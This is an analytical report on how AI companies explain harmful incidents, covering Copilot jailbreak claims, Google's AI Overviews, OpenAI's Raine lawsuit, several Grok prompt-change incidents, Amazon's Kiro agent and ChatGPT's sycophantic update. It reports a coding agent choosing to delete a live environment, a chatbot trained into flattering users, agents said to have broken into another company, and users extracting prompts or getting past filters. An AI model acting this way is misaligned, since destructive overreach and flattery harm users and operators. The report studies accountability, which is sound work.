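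An output that someone worked hard to obtain, or that came from an unrepresentative test, is a poor guide to what ordinary customers will see. Suppose a critic asks the online pharmacy's chatbot about doses 500 times, rewording the question until it gets one wrong, and then posts only that answer. The chatbot did give that answer, but parents who see the post may think it usually gets doses wrong. The pharmacy would be right to explain how the critic got the answer and how often such errors occur in normal use.

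An explanation that points to the user or the prompt can help people other than the company. Customers learn whether they are at risk, and if the company describes how the user got the output, other developers can test their own models for the same weakness. A company that apologised for every bad output as if it were typical would also mislead the public.

### How to tell whether it informs or deflects

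How fair it is to blame the user or the prompt depends on whether the company could have foreseen the use, whether its safeguard worked as advertised, and whether the company also says what it will change.

No company can predict the exact words a user will type. An incident seems less foreseeable the more specifically we describe it, so the most useful level of detail is the one at which engineers design safeguards. The pharmacy could not have known that this parent would enter 22 instead of 10 for the child's weight. But it could easily have expected some parents to enter pounds, and a single check for implausible weights would have caught most of these errors.

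Earlier incidents and the company's own rules are good evidence that a use was foreseeable. A company that forbids something in its terms of use must have expected some people to try it.

No safeguard stops every jailbreak, so one successful jailbreak does not prove that a company was careless. It is fairer to judge the safeguard by what the company told people beforehand. If the pharmacy advertised its chatbot as safe for worried parents, the safeguard should have withstood a typing error. Parents could have taken more care if the pharmacy had warned them that the chatbot could not detect a weight in the wrong unit.

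If the user were the only cause of a harmful output, the company would have nothing to change. A company that blames users and also announces stronger filters therefore admits, perhaps unintentionally, that it could have prevented some of the harm. That admission makes the explanation more useful, especially if the company specifies what it changed.

Someone who tricks a chatbot into abusing a stranger has done something wrong, however easy the trick was, but the company may also be responsible.

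### Microsoft on Copilot

In February 2024, people posted disturbing replies from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot on social media. Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked it about suicide and received a mixed message. Another user, who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder, asked it not to use emojis because they caused extreme pain. Copilot used them repeatedly and became hostile.

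Microsoft investigated and said users had deliberately tried to fool Copilot with "prompt injections", by which it meant jailbreaks. A spokesperson said the behaviour was limited to a few prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems" and was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended". According to Quartz, Microsoft also told Gizmodo that Fraser had tried to manipulate the chatbot. Fraser denied this, telling Bloomberg there was nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about what he did.

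Fraser's prompt was public, so readers could judge it. Microsoft did not identify in its statement which prompts it meant or explain what made them attacks. Its account is more plausible for the request about emojis, which looks like an attempt to provoke the chatbot. The user who made that request did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked for comment. However, Copilot could not determine whether this user was joking, and someone in real distress might have typed the same words.

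Whether or not Fraser was testing Copilot, the subject he raised was foreseeable, because a company that offers a chatbot to the general public should expect some people to ask it about suicide and mean it. Microsoft had also had a warning a year earlier, when the chatbot in its Bing search engine gave long, strange and highly personal replies. Davalos and Bass note that Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations for a time.

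Microsoft did not say what it meant by using the service "as intended". Without a definition, the claim is almost impossible to disprove, because the company can treat any conversation that goes wrong as unintended use.

The spokesperson said that Microsoft had strengthened its filters to help the system "detect and block these types of prompts". By announcing this change, Microsoft admitted that the filters had not been good enough. But the change targets prompts rather than how Copilot answers a person who may be in danger, and Microsoft gave no details that would let outsiders check it. The statement quoted in the press also left out most of the base response, since it expressed no sympathy for anyone who had received such a reply and didn't say where they could find help.

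Microsoft's disputed explanation may have outlasted the news coverage. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries, and it has at least two records of this case. The summary in *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* gives prompt injection as the cause, although a note below it mentions a report from at least one user of harmful replies without any manipulation. The summary in *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024) contrasts Microsoft's claims with reports of harmful replies in ordinary use. A researcher who counted causes using only the first summary would record a successful attack, and might conclude that companies only need better defences against jailbreaks, when they also need better answers for people in distress.

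### Google on AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes for Google's search results. Google launched them across the United States in May 2024, and users soon found one that recommended eating rocks and another that suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza. Gizmodo got an overview suggesting that Barack Obama was Muslim.

In her explanation, *AI Overviews: About last week*, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that Google had tested the feature extensively, but that nothing compares with having millions of people use it for many new kinds of search. She said some of these searches were nonsensical and seemed "aimed at producing erroneous results", and that "practically no one" had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread.

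Reid then explained that AI Overviews rely on pages that Google's ranking system finds, and that very few pages seriously discuss eating rocks, a gap Google calls a "data void". One of the few relevant pages was satire that a geological software company had republished, and the overview repeated the joke and linked to the page. Other bad answers came from sarcastic forum posts, and a small number came from misreading web pages.

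Google had advertised AI Overviews as summaries backed by top web results. This safeguard worked as designed for the question about rocks, but it did not ensure that the web result was serious. A smaller company can learn from this that linking an answer to a source does not make the answer reliable.

Reid also mentioned that people make billions of searches a day, and at that scale rare questions like the one about rocks are certain to come up. Google could have predicted that people would ask silly questions and that the web would contain silly answers, even though it could not have predicted this particular question. Gizmodo thought the errors unsurprising because earlier chatbots had also seemed to confuse satire with journalism. The blog Pixel Envy called the results "predictably bizarre".

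Odd queries also explain only some of the errors. Asking how to make cheese stick to a pizza, for example, is not strange. Reid attributed the bad advice to the forum post it came from, which explains the error better than anything the user did.

Reid also wrote that many screenshots were fake, and that Google had never shown the overviews that supposedly gave dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. If this was true, it was useful to say, and SCCT recommends denying false rumours of this kind. Reid advised anyone who saw such a screenshot to repeat the search. That is a reasonable check for a new screenshot but not for an old one, because Google was removing and correcting overviews at the time.

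The post is much more specific than Microsoft's statement about what changed. Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including:

- better detection of nonsensical queries that should not produce an overview
- less use of satire and humour
- less use of forum posts and other user-generated content where they could mislead
- restrictions on queries for which overviews had not been helpful

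People could test some of these changes by searching again, but a handful of searches would not show how often the system still failed. The one figure Reid gave was for content policy violations, which Google had found on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure counts only content such as potentially harmful or obscene material, not ordinary wrong answers. Reid did not give an error rate, saying only that accuracy was about the same as for another Google feature that displays extracts from web pages.

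Google did not apologise. Reid opened the post by saying that users were more satisfied with their search results, which Coombs would call bolstering. A writer at PC Gamer took the post as an attempt to make users feel ashamed of asking silly questions. That is a fair reaction to its tone, but the post did not blame only the users, since it also discussed the data void and the forum posts and included a list of changes.

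### OpenAI in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, accusing the company of design choices that put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI first responded by offering the family its "deepest sympathies" and saying that it was reviewing the lawsuit (Los Angeles Times, 2025). On the day of the lawsuit, it also published a blog post describing its efforts to improve ChatGPT, including progress in making its new model less flattering and less likely to encourage emotional reliance (Fortune, 2025).

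OpenAI took a different position in court on 25 November. According to Futurism, its lawyers wrote that, if the death had any "cause", Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" had caused or contributed to the harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also accused Adam of breaking its terms of use and deliberately working around its safety filters. The lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. They argued that he had shown risk factors for years before using ChatGPT, and had told it that people around him ignored his cries for help.

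On the same day, OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), in which it again expressed its deepest sympathies and promised to handle such cases with "care, transparency, and respect". The post did not mention misuse or the terms of use. OpenAI said that as a defendant it had to answer the allegations, that its answer included "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health, and that the complaint had quoted only parts of his conversations. It had given the court the full transcripts under seal. In an update on 17 December, OpenAI said that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision.

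The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement quoted by Carrier Management, he said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" and that it accused Adam of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI has a point about context, because suicide rarely has a single cause and a court should see the whole record before deciding what part ChatGPT played. The sentence about misuse also lists possible defences rather than describing what happened. Gizmodo noted that NBC News, which first reported it, did not link to the filing, so most readers saw the sentence without its context.

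But it is hard to accept that this use was "unforeseeable." ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, some of whom were bound to be in distress. OpenAI's app was rated 12+ and 13+, so its intended audience included 16-year-olds. A PC Gamer article about the filing cites OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI would have had no reason to write that rule if it had not expected anyone to raise the subject. In October 2024, six months before Adam's death, a family sued another chatbot company, Character.AI, for wrongful death. OpenAI could foresee that a vulnerable teenager would talk to ChatGPT about suicide, even if it could not foresee what would happen to Adam.

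OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals shows that a safeguard was working and that ChatGPT did not simply ignore the danger. But it also suggests that the system had detected a risk more than 100 times while the conversations continued. Fortune reports that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content. If they did so at the time, the company had the information it needed to do more than repeat a referral. If Adam disguised his intentions, as OpenAI argues, that may explain why some replies were wrong, but it does not explain why those warnings led to nothing stronger than a referral.

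His earlier difficulties may be relevant to the cause of his death, but they don't make his use improper. Such safeguards are meant for people with a history of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI did change its product after the lawsuit. It announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT, and alerts for parents if the system determines that a teenager may be in distress. According to *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026), it also formed an eight-person expert committee on well-being after an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission. These steps are a much better answer to the question about change than the court filing. Although parents can see whether the controls exist, only OpenAI knows how often the alerts fail to detect a teenager in distress.

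### Where the Raine case stands

On 3 February 2026, in an *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, the Superior Court of California grouped the Raines' case with 11 other lawsuits about ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The judge paused all 12 cases until the courts assigned a trial judge.

By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED reports in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published the same day, that the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. One of the newer cases concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, after OpenAI had announced its changes. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency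 services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The court has not tested that allegation, but it is a reason not to treat the changes as proof that OpenAI has solved the problem.

OpenAI's liability depends heavily on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that it is a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

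In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their complaints also allege that some guardrails are easy to get around. If the states prove this, it will be harder for OpenAI to defend itself by arguing that users bypassed its filters.

OpenAI has continued to argue that it could not foresee what users would do. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Foreseeability may be a harder question in this case, because people ask about violence for many harmless reasons and the victims were strangers to the user. Whether it is fair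 to blame the user depends on what the user typed.

### xAI and X on Grok's images

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of people who had not consented, including minors. X, the social network where Grok has its own account, put responsibility on the users who requested the images.

Users who ask Grok for sexual images of children deserve blame. They have not made an innocent mistake, and unlike the parent in the pharmacy case or Adam Raine, they are not the people harmed. X therefore had the strongest case of the four companies for blaming users. But it did not explain why Grok complied, and banning those users does not stop others from making the same request.

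Such requests were also foreseeable. The AI Incident Database already listed a case of AI-generated nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school, and any company that offers a public image generator should expect people to try to make similar images. In *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Orland, a journalist at Ars Technica, wrote that the system apparently lacked suitable safeguards, which would mean users did not have to bypass any.

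xAI said very little for itself at first. Reuters received an automated reply to its questions that read "Legacy Media Lies". Many news organisations instead quoted an apology from Grok's account, reporting that Grok deeply regretted the harm and a failure in its safeguards. But a user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology note". Another had asked for a "defiant non-apology", and Grok posted one that dismissed the controversy. Neither told the public anything about xAI's position.

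Some reports also repeated the claim that Grok was fixing the problem, although neither X nor xAI had confirmed it. This claim mattered more than the false remorse, because it might have led people whose photographs were online to think the danger was over. Orland argues that treating Grok as a spokesperson gives "an easy out" to the people who built it. Whether a chatbot can apologise hardly matters here, since nobody at the company had approved the message.

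By 2 January 2026, the Indian and French governments were reportedly investigating Grok's harmful outputs. Orland thought this might force xAI to respond. Investigators can ask which safeguards existed, who decided on them and what the company knew beforehand, and a company that blames only users does not answer these questions.

### What the experiments predict

Experimental results conflict on whether expressing empathy makes explanations like these less damaging. In the airline experiment by Jimenez Barreto and colleagues, blaming customers did less damage when the company also expressed empathy. This suggests that OpenAI's reputation would suffer less than Microsoft's, because OpenAI expressed sympathy and Microsoft apparently didn't. But in Choi's experiment, caring language did not make a denial more effective.

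How people encountered OpenAI's message may matter as much as its content. Participants in both experiments read the denial and the sympathy together, while OpenAI put its sympathy in a blog post and its accusation of misuse in a court filing. The Decoder covered both, but Futurism, Gizmodo and PC Gamer focused on the accusation, so many readers probably never saw the sympathy. Those who saw both could have found OpenAI insincere because of the contrast, a possibility neither experiment tested.

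The Raines accuse OpenAI of putting engagement before safety, which is a criticism of its values as well as its skill. Judging by the tax accountant experiments, this gives OpenAI a strong incentive to deny responsibility. But if a court finds against OpenAI, the denial could damage trust in the company more than an early admission would have. Microsoft took less risk with its explanation of Copilot's output. Fraser contradicted the explanation, but no court was going to examine Microsoft's records and settle the matter.

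Google's post shows that a statement can inform people without winning them over. Its explanation of the satirical page was the most useful thing any of the four companies told other developers, but it also gave critics something specific to mock. A vague sentence about "unusual queries" might have attracted less ridicule but taught nobody anything. PC Gamer's reaction is one journalist's opinion, so we can't tell whether the public agreed. Still, a company that judged the post by its press coverage could publish less next time.

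Grok's generated apology, by contrast, expressed regret and acknowledged a failure. Readers who took it for xAI's own statement may have thought better of the company, although xAI had admitted nothing and offered nothing to the people in the images. Those people also had no obvious person to complain to. In December 2025, Aaronson and Moreno searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that none named anyone on its staff, management or board who was accountable for responsible AI.

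## What does blaming a code change, a setting or an employee leave out?

xAI blamed three Grok incidents in 2025 on causes inside the company: an employee, an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and old code. Amazon gave a similar explanation in February 2026, after the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent had interrupted a cloud service. When Grok produced sexualised images in early 2026, however, X put the responsibility on users.

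### Why companies like this explanation

Suppose the online pharmacy announces that on Tuesday an employee told its chatbot to ask no questions, and that the company removed the instruction on Thursday. This sounds much more informative than "a technical fault", and it may be entirely true. Engineers usually record changes to their software, so they can see what changed just before a fault began. If undoing the change stops the fault, they have good reason to think the change caused it.

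A small change can also do a lot of damage. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, said that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

In Weiner's terms, such a cause is temporary, so people have less reason to expect a repeat. But undoing the change removes only the trigger. The parents also need to know why a single employee could change the instruction, whether anyone tested the new version, and why the pharmacy took two days to notice. If the process stays the same, another employee's edit can cause another overdose. Other pharmacies need this information too, because they will probably never employ this person but may also let staff edit the system prompt without review.

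SCCT classifies an employee's error as a preventable crisis, but if the employee acted without permission, the company can present itself as a victim of its own staff. This defense is less convincing once people ask who gave the employee access. Exxon had the same problem when it blamed the captain it had hired.

### February 2025: one employee

Shortly after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and got it to list its instructions. One was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". People who relied on Grok for a fair answer therefore missed evidence about xAI's owner and the US president.

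Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, replied on X that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). He wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

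The remark that the employee used to work at OpenAI, a rival with which Musk was publicly feuding, explains very little, because a person's former employer does not determine whether a change reaches the public. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, which is more useful because it means xAI had a review and the review failed. In his reported comments, he does not explain how the reviewers missed the change or promise a better review.

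Babuschkin argued instead that the system was "working as it should", because xAI kept its prompts open. This is partly true. Users could find the instruction because xAI let Grok reveal it, and the public might never have known about it if xAI had kept the prompt secret. But users found the mistake only after it had affected Grok's answers, and a proper review should have stopped it before then.

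Outsiders could check that the instruction had been removed, but not that Grok's answers had returned to normal. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using other controls, such as further training. The tests can't confirm this, because a chatbot's answers vary and Grok draws on posts and web pages that change. Publishing the prompt doesn't rule it out either. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more openness about such controls.

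### May 2025: an "unauthorized modification"

At about 3.15 am Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for Grok's account on X. Grok then answered questions about baseball, HBO and a photograph of a dog with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk had also promoted. Jen Golbeck, the University of Maryland computer scientist who had sent the dog photograph, told Newsday (2025) that someone had clearly "hard-coded" the answers because they were so alike.

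xAI posted an explanation late on Thursday. According to the text in VentureBeat, an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", which broke the company's policies and values. xAI made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
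- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to respond around the clock to bad answers that automated systems missed.

This explanation was better than the one in February. xAI admitted that someone had "circumvented" its review, and its promises addressed the change itself and also how such a change could reach the public and how long it could last.

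But xAI did not say who made the change, exactly how the new instruction was worded or how the person bypassed the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved. A company may have good reasons not to name or discuss an employee, but xAI's reason for withholding the instruction's wording is less clear, given that it was about to publish the rest of the prompt. Other developers would probably have learned most from how the person bypassed the review, since their own reviews may have the same weakness.

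The missing details also let people suspect that Musk was behind the change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that he often shares similar claims about South Africa. That is not evidence that he was responsible, but xAI could have addressed the suspicion by explaining who had access to the prompt and who had used that access. Some users asked Grok instead and were told that a "rogue employee" was to blame, a phrase that does not appear in xAI's statement.

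The modification may not explain all of Grok's outputs that week. On 15 May, a Grok reply questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, and The Decoder reports that xAI did not clarify whether the same change was responsible. Futurism quotes another reply that attributed the problem to a "programming error" on 14 May, but a chatbot's account of its own faults is unreliable. If the unauthorised instruction concerned only South Africa, the Holocaust reply probably had another cause, which xAI did not explain.

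### July 2025: "deprecated code"

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling the model to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the National Law Review, xAI also removed an instruction to research partisan questions deeply before answering.

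Because xAI had kept its promise to publish prompts, outsiders could see the new instructions almost immediately. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described them in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* on the morning of 8 July. That same day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic stereotypes. It also gave users detailed instructions for breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer, and attacking him.

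xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction on Tuesday, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, and paused Grok's replies. On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. Like Microsoft's first comment on Tay, this drew attention to the users. It was also a partial admission, since xAI was responsible for how compliant Grok was. But Grok had produced some of the Nazi references without anyone asking for them.

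xAI apologised late on Friday. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the statement at length. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had made an update that accidentally brought back "deprecated" instructions, meaning old ones that it no longer intended to use. They remained active for 16 hours.

xAI then identified the instructions responsible through ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to ignore its values in order to engage users, and to reinforce hate speech already present in a conversation.

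The apology was the most useful of the three statements because other developers could read xAI's instructions to Grok, test similar ones on their own models, and learn that telling a model to match a user's tone can make it adopt a bigoted one. It also improved on Musk's explanation by showing that users could manipulate Grok partly because xAI had told it to follow their lead.

However, "deprecated code" explains only how the old instructions came back. It does not explain why xAI had once thought them acceptable, why they were still in the system or why nobody caught their effect before the update went live. xAI also addressed its apology to the "many" who had experienced Grok's behaviour, and the passages Engadget quotes offer nothing to particular people Grok had targeted, such as Stancil.

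Those passages don't mention the weekend's instructions either, one of which was close in meaning to an instruction that xAI blamed. The timing gives xAI's account some support, because the posts that caused the outcry came after the 7 July update. But the "politically incorrect" instruction was still in place for part of 8 July and may have contributed. The statement gives only the conclusions of xAI's experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much difference each instruction made.

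The public also could not find the old instructions in xAI's published prompts. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, checked the history of those prompts and reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about people who are politically correct was not there. This doesn't contradict xAI, since the line could have been in code outside the published files, but it means the public had not seen everything xAI was telling Grok. Willison suggested that xAI update the published prompts automatically whenever it put a new one into use, instead of by hand.

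### Did the promises last?

| What xAI promised in May 2025 | What outsiders could see later |
|---|---|
| To publish Grok's system prompts | xAI was still publishing them regularly in November 2025, but the published history did not include a key instruction it blamed in July |
| To stop employees changing the prompt without review | The July update brought back harmful instructions, and outsiders could not inspect the review |
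| To monitor Grok's answers around the clock | The July instructions were active for 16 hours, and outsiders could not tell when the monitoring team had reacted |

xAI kept the first promise best. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found prompts for several Grok products in the collection. Anthropic published prompts for its Claude apps, though reportedly without the descriptions of some tools. The institute found no such transparency for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek, so xAI was doing more than most of its competitors. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a directory entry, suggests that the collection was still online about a year after xAI created it, but not whether xAI was keeping it up to date.

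Publication was especially helpful in mid-July 2025, when xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes looked up what Musk or the company had said. xAI explained the fault and posted the correction on GitHub. Willison (2025) highlights a new instruction that answers must not come from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Anyone could read the instruction, ask Grok for its opinion again and see whether the answer had changed.

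### When unusual causes keep occurring

The first time a company blames a single slip, people may reasonably attribute it to bad luck. Suppose a company with good checks has a 5% chance of letting a harmful prompt change through in any three months, and a company with weak checks has a 50% chance. A user who initially sees a 10% chance that the checks are weak should raise that to about 53% after one slip, and to about 92% after a second slip in the next three months.

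The user starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the checks are weak. Each slip is ten times as likely with weak checks, so the odds become 10 to 9 after one slip and 100 to 9 after two. The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that one slip does not affect the chance of another. But a company that learned from the first slip should make a second less likely, so a second slip gives people reason to doubt that it learned enough.

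In both February and May, xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without permission. After February, xAI knew this could happen and had almost three months to prevent it. A history of similar crises also tends to increase blame, and Newsday and Engadget both reminded readers of the February incident when they reported the May explanation.

In July, unlike in the earlier incidents, xAI did not say that anyone had acted without permission. The three incidents had different, unusual immediate causes (a new employee, a circumvented review and old code), but in each, instructions that changed Grok's behaviour went live before xAI caught their effects. Engineers could design a check for that general problem, whoever or whatever caused the next change.

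Three known incidents do not show that xAI's checks were worse than other developers'. Its openness made some of its mistakes easier to find, as in February, when users read the instruction. A company that hides its prompts could make the same mistake without anyone outside tracing it.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report that Amazon's AI tools had played a part in at least two outages at the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change an AWS system in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

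The newspaper also reported that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal that attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the incident had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. Amazon had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

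Amazon was right to correct the impression of a large outage. Readers who saw "AWS outage" in a headline could have thought that websites had stopped working, but the incident affected spending reports in part of mainland China. Amazon was also right about permissions, because an agent cannot delete a system it has no access to. The new safeguards are consistent with the cause Amazon named, although The Decoder thinks they are hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. They also show that Amazon's earlier procedures had let one engineer and an agent delete a system without a second check.

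"User error" is a misleading description because the user was an Amazon engineer working with Amazon's agent on Amazon's system. Amazon therefore controlled the permissions, the approval process and the tool.

The words "not AI" are harder to defend, because Amazon does not dispute in its post that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The agent's decision mattered as well as its permissions, as in OpenAI's example of the deleted desktop files. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that an AI agent made this one.

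Amazon sells Kiro, so its customers need to know whether an engineer with the same permissions would have made the same choice. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it had a commercial reason to defend Kiro, and outsiders can't check the claim without its records. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use.

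The two sides also disagreed about which part of Amazon the second outage affected. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. Someone who read only the rebuttal could easily have concluded that there had been no second event.

The Financial Times relied partly on anonymous employees, and Amazon had its own interests to protect. According to the newspaper, Amazon had written an internal post-mortem. Publishing it without the engineer's name could show what Kiro proposed, what the engineer approved and which permission was wrong.

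### Amazon's second rebuttal

A similar dispute followed in March, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping website in a single week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for an internal meeting. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and the second did not. The deletion alone does not show whether someone removed the reference because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

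Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code, and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Yet Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. Both the outdated wiki and the tool that presented its information as good advice contributed to the incident.

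This statement was more candid than the rebuttal about Kiro in one respect, because it acknowledged that the engineer's mistake alone did not determine the damage. Amazon said that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". However, it did not say which systems had failed, and it mentioned no changes beyond having "addressed the issue" and updated internal guidance.

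An individual user gave a more helpful explanation of a similar failure. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost years of course data while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the agent to misidentify what it could safely delete. Besides the setup mistake, Grigorev blamed his own decisions, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it both make and carry out the changes. Other engineers can restore those checks even if their laptops are set up correctly. Admitting this was probably easier for Grigorev than for Amazon, because he was not selling the agent and he recovered his data with help from AWS.

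## What do the fullest accounts contain, and what prompted them?

AI developers rarely publish post-mortems, which are written accounts of an incident's timeline, causes, missed warnings and planned changes. Amazon's post-mortem on the Kiro outage was an internal document. OpenAI has twice published something close to one, first after an April 2025 update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, and again after OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company in July 2026. Each time, OpenAI had already released a much shorter statement, and the later account included things that people at the company had known before that statement came out.

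### Why ChatGPT began to flatter people

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

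OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from that week, explained that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" from users. OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) to its own training and did not blame the users whose ratings had misled it. But readers would have assumed that nobody at OpenAI had noticed anything odd before the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer post from 2 May, corrected that impression. It first explained that during training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the kinds of answer that score highly become more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

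A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.4, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.50. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.60, although the scores from each signal are the same as before. Other developers could learn from this, because each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

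The post then described the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec discourages such behaviour. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it described in the post as "the wrong call".

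OpenAI could have mentioned the testers' doubts in its first post. It needed time to work out what had gone wrong in training, but it had considered the doubts before the release. Knowing about them also helps readers judge what kind of failure this was. The doubts were vague and the other results were good, so going ahead with the release looks more like poor judgement than dishonesty. However, readers have only OpenAI's word for how strongly the testers objected.

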